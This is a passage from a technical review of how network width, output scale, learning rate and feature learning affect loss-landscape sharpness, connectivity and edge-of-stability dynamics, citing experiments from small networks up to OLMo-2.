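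Width alone did not remove the barriers under every training setup. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003, which encourages low-rank weight matrices and leaves many units unused. When Ito and colleagues reduced it to 0.0001, large barriers remained in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and the two conditions no longer held. With Sophia, an optimiser that uses curvature estimates, the barriers shrank with width but stayed clearly above zero except on MNIST. Ito and colleagues did not retune the other settings for Sophia, so a different learning rate or stronger weight decay might have lowered the barriers further. The flatness of wide networks under random noise does not explain the results, since it would also keep the uncorrected loss low.

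### Sharpness and connectivity can change separately

A network can be at a flat minimum and still be cut off from other minima. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, examined both properties by varying width and batch size (smaller batches make SGD noisier) in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They trained five networks for each combination and measured sharpness using the largest eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian. They also looked for low-error paths between pairs of trained networks, this time allowing the paths to curve.

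Batch size mainly controlled sharpness. With very small batches and a constant learning rate, noise kept the training loss high and the Hessian large. Larger batches reduced the loss by more than a factor of ten and shrank the Hessian. Width had more influence on connectivity. Among networks with low loss and low curvature, the narrow ones had high barriers between them, while the wide ones had almost none. The connected networks also had higher test accuracy. The Hessian eigenvalues were nearly the same in both groups, so measuring curvature at a single minimum would not have distinguished them.

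The split was less clean when Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as practitioners usually do. They could still distinguish the same kinds of landscape, but among the well-connected networks, larger batches now tended to increase the Hessian. So whether larger batches increase or decrease sharpness depends on the rest of the training setup.

When Yang and colleagues replaced more of the labels with wrong ones, connectivity got worse, but the Hessian of networks with low training loss barely changed. With 10% wrong labels, some narrow networks had their best test accuracy in the sharp, high-loss region, before they had fitted the data. Test accuracy also dipped between the regions, resembling the peak in test error that Spigler and colleagues had found at the fitting threshold.

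At a given width, training on more data made connectivity worse, so networks had to be wider to keep their minima connected on larger datasets. In a translation task, six-layer transformers still had barriers at an embedding size of 512, the largest that Yang and colleagues tried. They searched for each path by training a curve, and this search may have missed low-error paths where they measured barriers.

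## When does a wider network stop learning features?

Widening a network in NTP brings it closer to being linear in its weights, so its hidden features change less during training. Widening a network in SP has the same effect if the learning rate falls as 1/N. An experiment that compares narrow and wide networks under either rule therefore changes both the number of units and the amount of feature learning, and either could cause a difference in sharpness or test error.

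A network of modest width can also be lazy if its output multiplier is large. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat an experiment from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 200 ReLU units to imitate a target made of three such units. With an output multiplier of 0.1/N, the hidden weights grew and turned towards the directions of the target's units. With the same width and a multiplier of 30/N, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

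### Varying output scale and width separately

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, used such a multiplier to separate the two effects. They trained

F(x) = α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)],

where f is a network in NTP, w₀ is its initial weights and α is the output scale. Setting α = 1 gives NTP, and α = 1/√N gives μP. Subtracting the initial output makes F start at zero. Without this step, a large α would magnify the random initial output, and training did not converge.

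Most of the networks had three hidden layers and a smooth version of ReLU. They learned to sort 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images into two groups, each made of five of the original ten classes. Geiger and colleagues varied α over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths and trained 10 to 20 networks from different random starts for each setting. They used full-batch gradient descent with very small steps, so batch noise and large learning rates can't explain the results. They stopped training when the network classified every training example correctly by a set margin.

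A large α keeps the weights near their starting point because a small move is enough to fit the targets. For targets of size 1, F has to change by about 1, so f has to change by only about 1/α. The gradient of f has length of order 1 for any α, so the weights need to move only about 1/α.

Training is lazy when the gradient changes little over that distance. In NTP, ∇²f has a norm of about 1/√N, so the gradient changes by about 1/(α√N), which is small when α√N is much larger than 1. The boundary between lazy training and feature learning should therefore lie near α = 1/√N, which is 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

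The toy model from the earlier sections gives an exact version of this argument. For a target of 1, an initial output near zero and very small steps, training multiplies the NTK by √(1 + 1/(α²N)), the factor listed in the table.

| Output scale α | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 1.00005 | 1.0000005 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.005 | 1.00005 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 1.41 | 1.005 |

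The growth of the NTK shrinks toward zero as the network widens at a fixed output scale (moving right along a row), but stays exactly the same if α√N is held fixed as the network widens (moving diagonally down and to the right).

### The boundary in deep networks

Geiger and colleagues found the same pattern in their deep networks. They got a separate curve for each width when they plotted the relative change in the NTK against α, but the curves overlapped when they plotted it against α√N. The change became as large as the initial NTK when α was about 1/√N.

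The test error also changed at this boundary. For large α√N, it matched that of a model whose NTK was frozen at its initial value. The error curves for different widths also lined up, but only after Geiger and colleagues shifted and stretched each one, so the comparison shows where the transition happens but doesn't show that networks of different widths have the same error.

The boundary also follows from how quickly the features move. Geiger and colleagues divided the loss by α², so a lazy network fits the data in a time of order 1 whatever its output scale. In the toy model, each weight then moves at a speed of about 1/(α√N), so it takes about α√N to change by roughly its own size. If α√N = 100, the weights have changed by only around 1% when training ends. If α√N is well below 1, the features change before the network has fitted anything. In the deep networks, the time the loss took to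 halve was proportional to α√N in the feature-learning regime, and the loss then dropped sharply.

By that time the hidden units have become aligned, and their contributions to the output add up instead of partly cancelling. This raises f from order 1 to order √N, so F reaches about α√N. If that is still too small to fit the targets, the weights have to grow. Suppose all d layers grow by the same factor g. The output grows by gᵈ, so g has to be about (α√N)^(−1/d). The NTK grows by g^(2d − 2), or

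(α√N)^(−(2 − 2/d)).

The exponent 2 − 2/d also appeared in the formula for the flattest minimum of a deep linear network. Geiger and colleagues present their argument for it as heuristic, but it agreed well with their measurements. The predicted exponent was 1.33 and the measured one 1.25 with three weight matrices, compared with 1.67 and 1.7 with six. ReLU networks had an additional regime between the two, in which the change in the NTK fell only as 1/√α. Geiger and colleagues attribute this regime to the kinks that the weights cross as they move.

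Haas and colleagues show that the hidden layers of an SP network can keep learning features as the network widens. This happens at the larger learning rates that cross-entropy allows, which fall only as 1/√N, and the amount of feature learning then does not depend on width. Two experiments that widen the same SP network can therefore disagree about whether training becomes lazy because they use different losses or learning rates.

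### Random starts and ensembles

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts give slightly different outputs. Geiger and colleagues found that, at fixed α√N, the variance of the outputs across starts fell as 1/N in both regimes, so the typical difference fell as 1/√N. In the lazy regime, this scaling was clear only with smaller training sets or wider networks. The initial NTK varies by a similar fraction between random starts.

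Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces the variation due to random initialization. If the variance is proportional to 1/N, an average of 20 networks of width 100 varies about as much as one network of width 2,000, with about a twentieth as many weights between hidden layers. Geiger and colleagues found that the test error of such an ensemble hardly depended on width when α√N was fixed. So in their experiments, wider networks did better because their outputs depended less on the initialization.

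Geiger and colleagues had earlier reported that, at a fixed α, ensembles did best at an intermediate width and got worse beyond it. They now attribute this decline to the change of regime rather than to extra width itself, since widening at fixed α increases α√N and eventually makes the networks lazy.

The random initialization matters more when there is more training data. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials and measured the number of examples, n, at which ensembling halved the test error. For this task, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as 1/n², while the variance from the random initialization is about 1/N, where N is the width. The two are equal when n is proportional to √N, and the measured threshold followed this rule, so a hundredfold increase in width raises it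 only tenfold. Stronger feature learning also raised the threshold, and lazy networks gained more from ensembling than feature-learning ones.

### Which regime gives the lower test error?

Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks had a lower test error in the lazy regime than with feature learning on most datasets they tried, including handwritten digits and letters, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. An exception was a version of the digits reduced to ten numbers per image, where feature learning was slightly better. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, but neither regime was clearly better on Fashion-MNIST. The optimiser does not explain the difference between the two architectures on CIFAR-10, because the fully connected network still did better in the lazy regime when trained with Adam, the optimiser used for the convolutional network.

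These results come from small training sets that the networks saw many times. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) instead gave the networks new examples at every step. They used γ = 1/(α√N), which is larger when feature learning is stronger. Networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1 if they trained long enough. With shorter training, a large γ could give worse results because the loss stayed on a plateau for a long time before it dropped. The advantage of lazy fully connected networks in the 2020 results may therefore depend on having little data, rather than hold for this architecture in general.

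### Networks that keep learning features as they widen

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tests how much width still matters when the amount of feature learning is held fixed. The networks used μP, and most experiments did not repeat data.

Vyas and colleagues first compared μP with NTP by training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with settings that made the two identical at a width of 128. Wider networks learned more slowly in NTP, and their NTKs became less aligned with the correct labels, whereas in μP wider networks learned slightly faster.

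In μP, sufficiently wide networks had almost the same loss throughout training. They also gave similar outputs on individual test examples and had similar hidden representations. The width at which this happened depended on the task:

| Task | Network | Width for nearly consistent loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, one pass through 5 million images | Residual network | about 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes with heavily altered images | Residual network | about 512 |
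| Wikitext-103, one pass through the text | Transformer | about 4,000 |

On the two harder tasks, narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind. Wider networks kept up for longer. The loss late in training fitted A·N^(−β) + B, where N is the width and β differed between tasks. Existing theory for small corrections to the infinite-width limit predicts β = 1 for every task, so it does not describe these late gaps.

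Ensembling removed only part of the gap. On the harder tasks, a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones, which seems to contradict the results of Geiger and colleagues. The tasks may account for the difference. Geiger and colleagues used a two-way classification that every network fitted completely, so width could help mainly by reducing random variation. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks also share an error that averaging can't remove.

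Vyas and colleagues traced the source of this shared error in a simpler case, a lazy network learning a quadratic polynomial. The eigenvalues of the average NTK were nearly the same at every width. But in narrow networks, more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and a network learns those parts of the target slowly. They saw the same pattern in the final NTKs of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m. For the squared loss, the sharpness near a perfect fit depends only on the NTK's largest eigenvalue, so two networks can be equally sharp and still learn at different speeds.

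Networks of different widths behaved less consistently when they trained on repeated data. After many passes over 200,000 images, their test errors converged, but their training losses still differed at the largest widths. When noise replaced half the labels in a 50,000-image dataset, some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

### When does width reduce forgetting?

The same confound led to conflicting results in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. Some researchers found that wide networks forget less, while others found that this advantage disappears with longer training.

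Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes each. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy on a task after training on the later ones. Wider networks forgot less under NTP but not under μP.

They then varied the width and the feature-learning strength γ separately. Below a γ of about 0.1, features changed little, forgetting was low and extra width reduced it further. Above this value, forgetting rose sharply and extra width did not help. At every width, average accuracy over the five tasks was highest at a γ of about 0.1. But when the networks trained on all the classes together, both more width and more feature learning lowered the test error.

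These results also explain the trend in NTP. Graldi and colleagues made NTP and μP identical at a width of 64 and γ = 1, so an NTP network of width N is the same as a μP network with γ = √(64/N). Increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 lowers γ from 1 to 0.125, close to the value below which forgetting is low. Longer training counteracts this by giving the features more time to change, which is how Graldi and colleagues explain why the advantage disappears.

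The sharp transition might partly reflect the learning rate, which they increased in proportion to γ². They note that this scaling suits lazy networks but may make the learning rate too large for networks with strong feature learning. The benefit of laziness also depends on the tasks, as the best γ moved towards 1 when the tasks were more similar. In deep linear networks, *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) likewise finds that lazy and feature-learning networks differ in how they trade off reusing old data against adapting to a new task. It also finds that widening the networks does not remove the difference between training jointly on past tasks and training on each task separately.

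### How to read a plot of sharpness against width

A plot of sharpness against width can show a trend that comes entirely from the change of regime. For example, suppose we fix α = 0.1 in the toy model and widen it from 100 to 10,000 hidden units. The NTK of F starts at 2α² = 0.02 at both widths. After training, the sharpness is 0.028 in the narrow network and 0.020 in the wide one, a fall of 29%. If we instead hold α√N at 1 and multiply the sharpness by N to account for the learning rate, the final value is 2.8 at both widths.

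Scaled sharpness corrects for the units of the weights, but it does not by itself remove this confound, because the networks may still differ in how much their features have changed. In the example with α = 0.1, the learning rate has no width factor, so the scaled sharpness falls by the same 29%.

The output scale can also change the sharpness a great deal when the width is fixed. In the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues (2024), the final sharpness was proportional to γ⁻² in lazy networks and to γ^(−2/d) in networks with very strong feature learning. They derive both from a network with one unit per layer, all of whose weights start at 1 and stay equal to a single number w. Its output is (wᵈ − 1)/γ, and fitting a target of 1 requires w = (1 + γ)^(1/d). The curvature there is

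(d²/γ²)(1 + γ)^(2 − 2/d).

With two layers, this is 440 for γ = 0.1, 8 for γ = 1 and 0.44 for γ = 10. Part of this variation comes from the learning rate, which has to be smaller for small γ. Correcting for it with a factor of γ², which suits lazy networks, gives 4.4, 8 and 44. These corrected values increase with γ because the weights grow during training.

The rest of the spectrum changes too. For ten-class problems with the squared loss, lazy networks had ten outlying eigenvalues that stayed nearly constant during training. In networks with strong feature learning, many eigenvalues grew large and no separate group of outliers remained. A plot of the largest eigenvalue alone would not show this difference.

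An experiment that isolates the effect of width therefore has to hold α√N fixed, for example by using μP with a constant γ. One that isolates the effect of feature learning has to vary α at one width. In preliminary measurements on the five-task problem, Graldi and colleagues found that width had a noticeable effect on the scaled sharpness even at fixed γ. They suggest this may come from learning several tasks in turn.

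Some of the best-known evidence on width predates this distinction. Li and colleagues found flatter minima when they multiplied the number of channels in their image classifiers by up to eight. They did not vary the output scale separately, so we can't tell from their plots how much of the flattening came from the extra channels and how much from any change in feature learning.

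## How does sharpness change during training at different widths?

Sharpness can rise several hundredfold during a single run, so a comparison between widths depends on when in training we measure it. The comparison also depends on the learning rate η, because gradient descent can't stay for long where the sharpness is far above 2/η.

### The course of a single run

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, divide training at a constant learning rate η into four stages. The sharpness changes quickly in the first few steps, usually decreasing, and then stays roughly level for a while. After that it climbs steadily over a long period, which is called progressive sharpening, and finally levels off near 2/η, at the edge of stability. The first two stages are so short that they are easy to miss on an ordinary time axis.

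Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained their width-200 tanh network at η = 2/600, a learning rate chosen to keep the sharpness below the edge of stability at 2/η = 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until training stopped, when the network classified 99% of its training images correctly. In a larger convolutional network (a VGG) trained on CIFAR-10 with vanishingly small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Ordinary gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 to stay below the edge throughout training on that network.

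With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again at the end of training, as the classifier becomes confident.

Researchers still don't fully understand why progressive sharpening happens. The growth of the NTK in the toy model is one cause, but under NTP this growth is only about 1.6% at a width of 32, far smaller than the increases in real networks.

### How a large learning rate moves the weights to a flatter region

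Training can also start with a sharpness above 2/η. On a quadratic loss this would make gradient descent diverge, but a network often recovers. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out how this happens in the toy model under NTP, with a single example and a target of zero. In this case the output f and the NTK λ follow two exact rules:

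f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/N) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/N)(ηλ − 4)

The first rule is multiplication by 1 − ηλ, plus a correction that is tiny when N is large. The second has two opposing terms. Moving the output towards zero shortens the weight vectors, which lowers λ by 4ηf²/N, while the length of the step itself raises λ by η²f²λ/N. So λ falls as long as ηλ is below 4.

Suppose that λ starts at 2 and f at 1. The usual limit on the learning rate is then 2/λ = 1, and we train at η = 1.5. At first f²/N is negligible, so each step multiplies f by about −2 and the loss by about 4. In an infinitely wide network this would continue forever. At finite width, f² eventually becomes comparable to N, and λ starts to fall quickly. Once λ is below 2/η ≈ 1.33, the output can shrink to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. Running the two rules at three widths gives these results:

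| Width N | Steps until the loss peaks | Peak loss (starting from 0.5) | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | about 17 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 7 | about 1,600 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 180,000 | 0.12 |

The output grows exponentially until it reaches a size of about √N, so the number of steps grows as log N, and a network a hundred times wider takes only three or four more steps. The peak loss grows roughly in proportion to N. All three runs end at a much flatter minimum than the one with λ ≈ 2 that training with a small learning rate would reach.

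If the learning rate is above 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial NTK, the second rule increases λ and training diverges. The toy model therefore has a lazy phase below 2/λ₀, a catapult phase between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and a divergent phase above 4/λ₀. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) likewise states that wide networks behave like linear models only at learning rates below 2/λ₀.

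Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three phases in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with the squared loss. For ReLU networks, the upper limit was about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀. The catapult usually ends within about the first hundred steps, before much progressive sharpening.

Catapults do not explain why wide SP networks can train at such large learning rates. Haas and colleagues simulated the same dynamics in SP and found that the largest stable rate still fell as 1/N. The initial NTK grows in proportion to N, so a limit of 4/λ₀ shrinks as fast as 2/λ₀ and is only twice as high.

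### What holds the sharpness at the edge

A network that starts below the edge reaches it by progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues followed one run at η = 0.01, where the edge is at 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew, as they would on a quadratic loss, but were at first too small to affect the loss noticeably. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then started falling again, and the sharpness stayed close to 200 from then on.

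Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained the recovery by a feedback loop. Let x be the displacement of the weights along the steepest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. On a quadratic loss, each step would multiply x by 1 − ηS, which equals −(1 + ηy). If 2/η is 200 and the sharpness is 210, then ηy = 0.1, and the size of x grows 2.6-fold in ten steps.

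The swing in turn changes the sharpness. When the weights alternate between the two walls of a valley, the average loss they experience is higher than the loss on the valley floor by about ½Sx². Gradient descent reduces this extra loss too, by moving along the valley to where S is smaller. In the Taylor expansion of the loss this comes from the third-order term, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. The sharpness then changes by

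y ← y + η(A − ½Bx²),

where A is the rate at which an ordinary gradient step would raise the sharpness, and B is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient, not counting its component along the steepest direction.

The two rules produce a cycle. While x is small, A is larger than ½Bx², and the sharpness S rises past 2/η. This makes x grow until ½Bx² exceeds A, and S falls. Once S is below 2/η, x shrinks and the cycle starts again. Averaged over many steps, the weights follow nearly the same path as gradient descent constrained to keep S at or below 2/η.

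This also accounts for an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new edge of 300. The higher learning rate, rather than a lack of sharper regions, had been limiting the sharpness.

The explanation assumes that A is positive, so it doesn't explain why progressive sharpening happens. The timing of the cycle can also depend on rounding. In *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, Yoo, Song and Yun trained a network of width 32 at several levels of numerical precision. Higher precision delayed the drop in sharpness, up to about 256 bits. That fits the feedback loop, since higher precision lets the swings shrink further while the network is below the edge, and they then take longer to grow back.

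### Do wider networks sharpen less?

To compare progressive sharpening across widths, we have to remove the 2/η ceiling on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues did this with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with cross-entropy loss and five random starts for each width.

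Under NTP, both the peak sharpness and its ratio to the initial sharpness fell, on average, as width increased. This agrees with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the NTK stays constant, so the ratio is 1 for the squared loss. But widening a network under NTP also makes its training lazier, so the experiment can't show that the extra units themselves reduce sharpening.

In SP, the ratio again fell with width, but it was uncertain whether it was approaching 1. The peak also tended to fall, although the trend was unclear between widths 512 and 1,024. The peak can't fall indefinitely, because it is never lower than the initial sharpness, which grows in proportion to N in wide SP networks.

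The loss function may matter as well. Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the squared loss, using three-layer tanh networks of width 64 to 2,048 and 10,000 images, and did not find that sharpening clearly decreased with width. They therefore left width off their list of the main factors behind sharpening, which includes network depth and dataset size.

They also measured the average final sharpness of networks trained with gradient flow to tell cats from dogs. The figures below are for 300 training images. SiLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

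| Network | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 3 layers | 510 | 552 | 615 |
| Tanh, 5 layers | 624 | 670 | 733 |
| SiLU, 3 layers | 236 | 234 | 239 |
| SiLU, 5 layers | 203 | 188 | 183 |

Making the network four times as wide raised the final sharpness by about 20% in the tanh networks and lowered it by 10% in the deeper SiLU network. The amount of data had a much larger effect. Using 100 images instead of 300 lowered the final sharpness of the three-layer tanh network of width 512 from 510 to 248.

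These numbers don't necessarily contradict the 2021 experiment. The networks used PyTorch's default initialization, a form of SP, so their initial sharpness should grow with width. A wider network could therefore end training sharper even if its sharpness grew by a smaller factor. The claim that wider networks sharpen less can safely be made only about the relative increase under NTP. In SP, whether final sharpness rises or falls with width depends on the activation function and probably on the loss.

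### Learning rates in units of the initial sharpness

The early stages depend on width too. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) wrote the learning rate as c divided by the initial sharpness, so that c = 2 is the stability limit for a quadratic loss. They varied c, width and depth in fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, under both NTP and SP, and found four kinds of early behaviour. At small c, the loss and the sharpness both fall. At larger c, the loss rises temporarily while the sharpness still falls, as in the toy model's catapult. At still larger c, both rise before falling, and beyond a further limit training diverges.

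The values of c that separate these behaviours vary widely between networks. The table lists them for two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss.

| Smallest c at which ... | 5 layers, 512 channels | 10 layers, 128 channels |
|---|---|---|
| the loss rises at first | 2.8 | 36.8 |
| the sharpness also rises at first | 5.7 | 39.4 |
| training diverges | 17.1 | 48.5 |

At c = 10, loss and sharpness both spike in the wide, shallow network, while the narrow, deep one trains smoothly into a flatter region. At c = 40, the wide, shallow network diverges, but the narrow, deep one can still train.

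These two networks differ in both depth and width. When Kalra and Barkeshli varied width alone and averaged over ten random starts, they found the same pattern for the first threshold. In very wide networks, the loss began to spike at c ≈ 2, as the theory predicts. In narrower ones, this threshold rose until it met the value of c at which training diverged, leaving almost no range in which the loss spiked and then recovered. Making the networks deeper had a similar effect to making them narrower.

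Under the squared loss, narrower networks diverged at a larger c than wider ones in some settings and at a smaller c in others. Under cross-entropy, narrower networks consistently diverged at a smaller c, and the loss in wide networks began to spike at about c = 4 instead of 2.

The correction η²f²/N in the toy model shows one way narrow networks can avoid the spike. It opposes the sign-flipping jump and is larger when N is small. With four hidden units, an initial output of 1 and an NTK of 2, the loss first rises when the learning rate exceeds 2.3/λ₀. With 10,000 units, the threshold is almost exactly 2/λ₀. Kalra and Barkeshli found all four behaviours in this kind of linear network as well.

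They also found that, with the squared loss, the sharpness on the plateau after the first few steps began to drop markedly once c passed about 2. So in narrow or deep networks, a wide range of learning rates, from c ≈ 2 up to the first threshold in the table, moves training to a much flatter region without the loss ever rising. This range nearly disappears in very wide networks, where reaching a flatter region requires a catapult.

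A catapult can happen without the weights crossing a loss barrier. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after the early stage of training. In the wide convolutional network, this line had no barrier until c reached about 5.7, where the sharpness also began to spike. At smaller values of c, the loss rose during training, but the loss along the line stayed below its initial value.

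The phase diagram applies only to networks that are not too deep for their width. In fully connected networks, the results became too noisy to interpret when the depth exceeded about a sixteenth of the width.

### Why two widths can have the same sharpness

Differences in progressive sharpening between a narrow and a wide network disappear if both reach the edge of stability, where sharpness is 2/η. The measured effect of width therefore depends on the learning rate η. Suppose gradient flow would take the narrow network to a sharpness of 600 and the wide one to 100. At η = 0.002 the edge is at 1,000, so neither network reaches it, and the narrow one ends up six times as sharp. At η = 0.01 the edge is at 200, which stops the narrow network but not the wide one, so the narrow one ends up only twice as sharp. At η = 0.04 the edge is at 50, and both networks settle there.

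If the learning rate changes with width, the edge moves with it. The scaled sharpness at the edge is the same at every width under any parameterization, so a match there reflects the learning rate rather than the landscape. Comparing the curves before the edge is more informative. They can match there in μP because features change by the same amount at every width.

For two-layer linear networks, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) derives the threshold from a construction that does not depend on width. As the learning rate passes the threshold, an oscillation that repeats every two steps appears gradually.

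To separate the contributions of model and optimiser, Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10: a two-layer fully connected network, a four-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer. For the fully connected network they used ten optimisers, all SGD or variants with some form of momentum. They varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 1 and ran each combination for 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096 images.

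Momentum makes each gradient count several times, so Lee and Lee multiplied the learning rate by the total weight that a gradient eventually receives. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this effective rate is ten times the nominal one. When they plotted the final sharpness against it, the curves for all ten optimisers nearly coincided over a wide range and formed three regimes:

- At low rates, the final sharpness falls as the rate increases, and the loss barely improves.
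- At intermediate rates, the final sharpness rises with the rate and the loss drops quickly.
- At high rates, the network is at the edge, and the sharpness is inversely proportional to the rate.

The first two regimes largely correspond to stages of a single run. All runs had the same number of steps, so those with low rates reached only the early stages. When Lee and Lee plotted sharpness against the number of steps times the effective rate, the low-rate runs fell on a single curve.

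Polyak and Nesterov momentum gave almost identical sharpness before training reached the edge of stability, but different values at the edge, as their different stability limits predict. The three architectures each followed a different sharpness curve before the edge, but all had the same edge when trained with the same optimiser.

Lee and Lee did not vary width. If width acts as architecture does in their experiments, it should change how sharpness evolves before training reaches the edge of stability and the learning rate at which training starts to reach it, but not the sharpness at the edge. The gradient-flow results of Cohen and colleagues are consistent with this, since they show that width changes the path of sharpness under gradient flow, which has no edge of stability.

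Lee and Lee also found that sharpness can end up lower than it started, instead of progressively increasing, if the learning rate is so high that the edge of stability lies below the initial sharpness. Because a wide SP network has high initial sharpness, this would happen at lower learning rates than in a narrow one.

### Sharpness under mini-batch SGD

With small batches, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and it settles lower as the batches get smaller. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, does settle at 2/η. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients.

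In experiments with SGD, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there whatever the batch size, while the sharpness of the full loss levelled off at a lower value. Increasing the learning rate or reducing the batch size partway through training set off a catapult if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Otherwise, the weights just jittered more. SGD always jitters because its gradients are noisy, so this test is better evidence of an edge of stability than the oscillation is.

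Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower sharpness by adding noise to the feedback loop. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Each step then adds η²σ² to the average of x². For the swing to stay the same size, the rest of the update has to shrink it slightly, so the sharpness must lie below 2/η. The average change in sharpness must also be zero, which requires the average of x² to equal 2A/B. Combining the two conditions gives a gap of

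2/η − S = ηBσ²/(4A).

Halving the size of a small batch roughly doubles σ², and therefore the gap, if A and B stay the same. When every batch contains the full dataset, σ² is zero and the sharpness returns to 2/η. Measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the formula.

For comparisons between widths, this weakens the argument that the learning rate alone sets the sharpness. A, B and σ² are properties of the network and the data, and any of them may change with width, so two networks of different widths can have the same batch sharpness at the same learning rate and batch size but settle at different values of ordinary sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano varied the batch size, learning rate and architecture, as did Liao and colleagues, but neither group tested width separately.

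### Following sharpness in language models

Most of these measurements come from networks with at most about ten million weights. Finding the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products, and some of the fast software that large language models rely on can't compute them. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid these products by using a measure called critical sharpness. It is defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would increase the loss.

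The search for η_c doubles or halves a trial learning rate until one value lowers the loss and another raises it, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

Critical sharpness is usually lower than ordinary sharpness. On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, it is the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. In the first section's example with curvatures of 20 and 1, a gradient with equal components along both directions gives a critical sharpness of 10.5. A single step would then increase the loss only at learning rates above about 0.19, even though repeated steps diverge at any rate above 0.1. The two measures agree only when the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature.

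Training can look different depending on which sharpness is measured. In a small fully connected network trained on the full dataset, Kalra and colleagues saw the ordinary sharpness rise gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the edge of stability. With smaller batches, both rose gradually from the start.

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size. The relevant sharpness is therefore that of the Hessian rescaled by those step sizes. With momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay, its edge of stability is at 38/η, where η is the learning rate. In a GPT-style model, both this rescaled sharpness and the critical sharpness fell as the learning rate rose during warmup, levelled off while it was constant, and rose when it was lowered.

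Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training and a later stage on a curated data mix. The learning rate fell during most of this time, which raised the edge and left room for the increase. Progressive sharpening therefore occurs at practical scale, but these measurements can't show how far sharpness would have risen at a constant learning rate.

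Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, report a trend that they present as contrary to progressive sharpening. In models with 93 and 170 million parameters, sharpness was very low at initialization, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. But the fall came early in training, when the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 was also falling, so the two studies may describe different parts of the same curve.

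The early fall in sharpness affects how long the learning rate warmup needs to be. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak learning rates made the spikes larger. Over most of the range they tested, a higher peak rate needed a proportionally longer warmup.

Zhou and colleagues compared models of different total size, and Kalra and colleagues followed a single 7-billion-parameter model, so neither study shows whether a wider language model sharpens more or less than a narrower one of the same depth.

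## Can curvature be made the same at every width?

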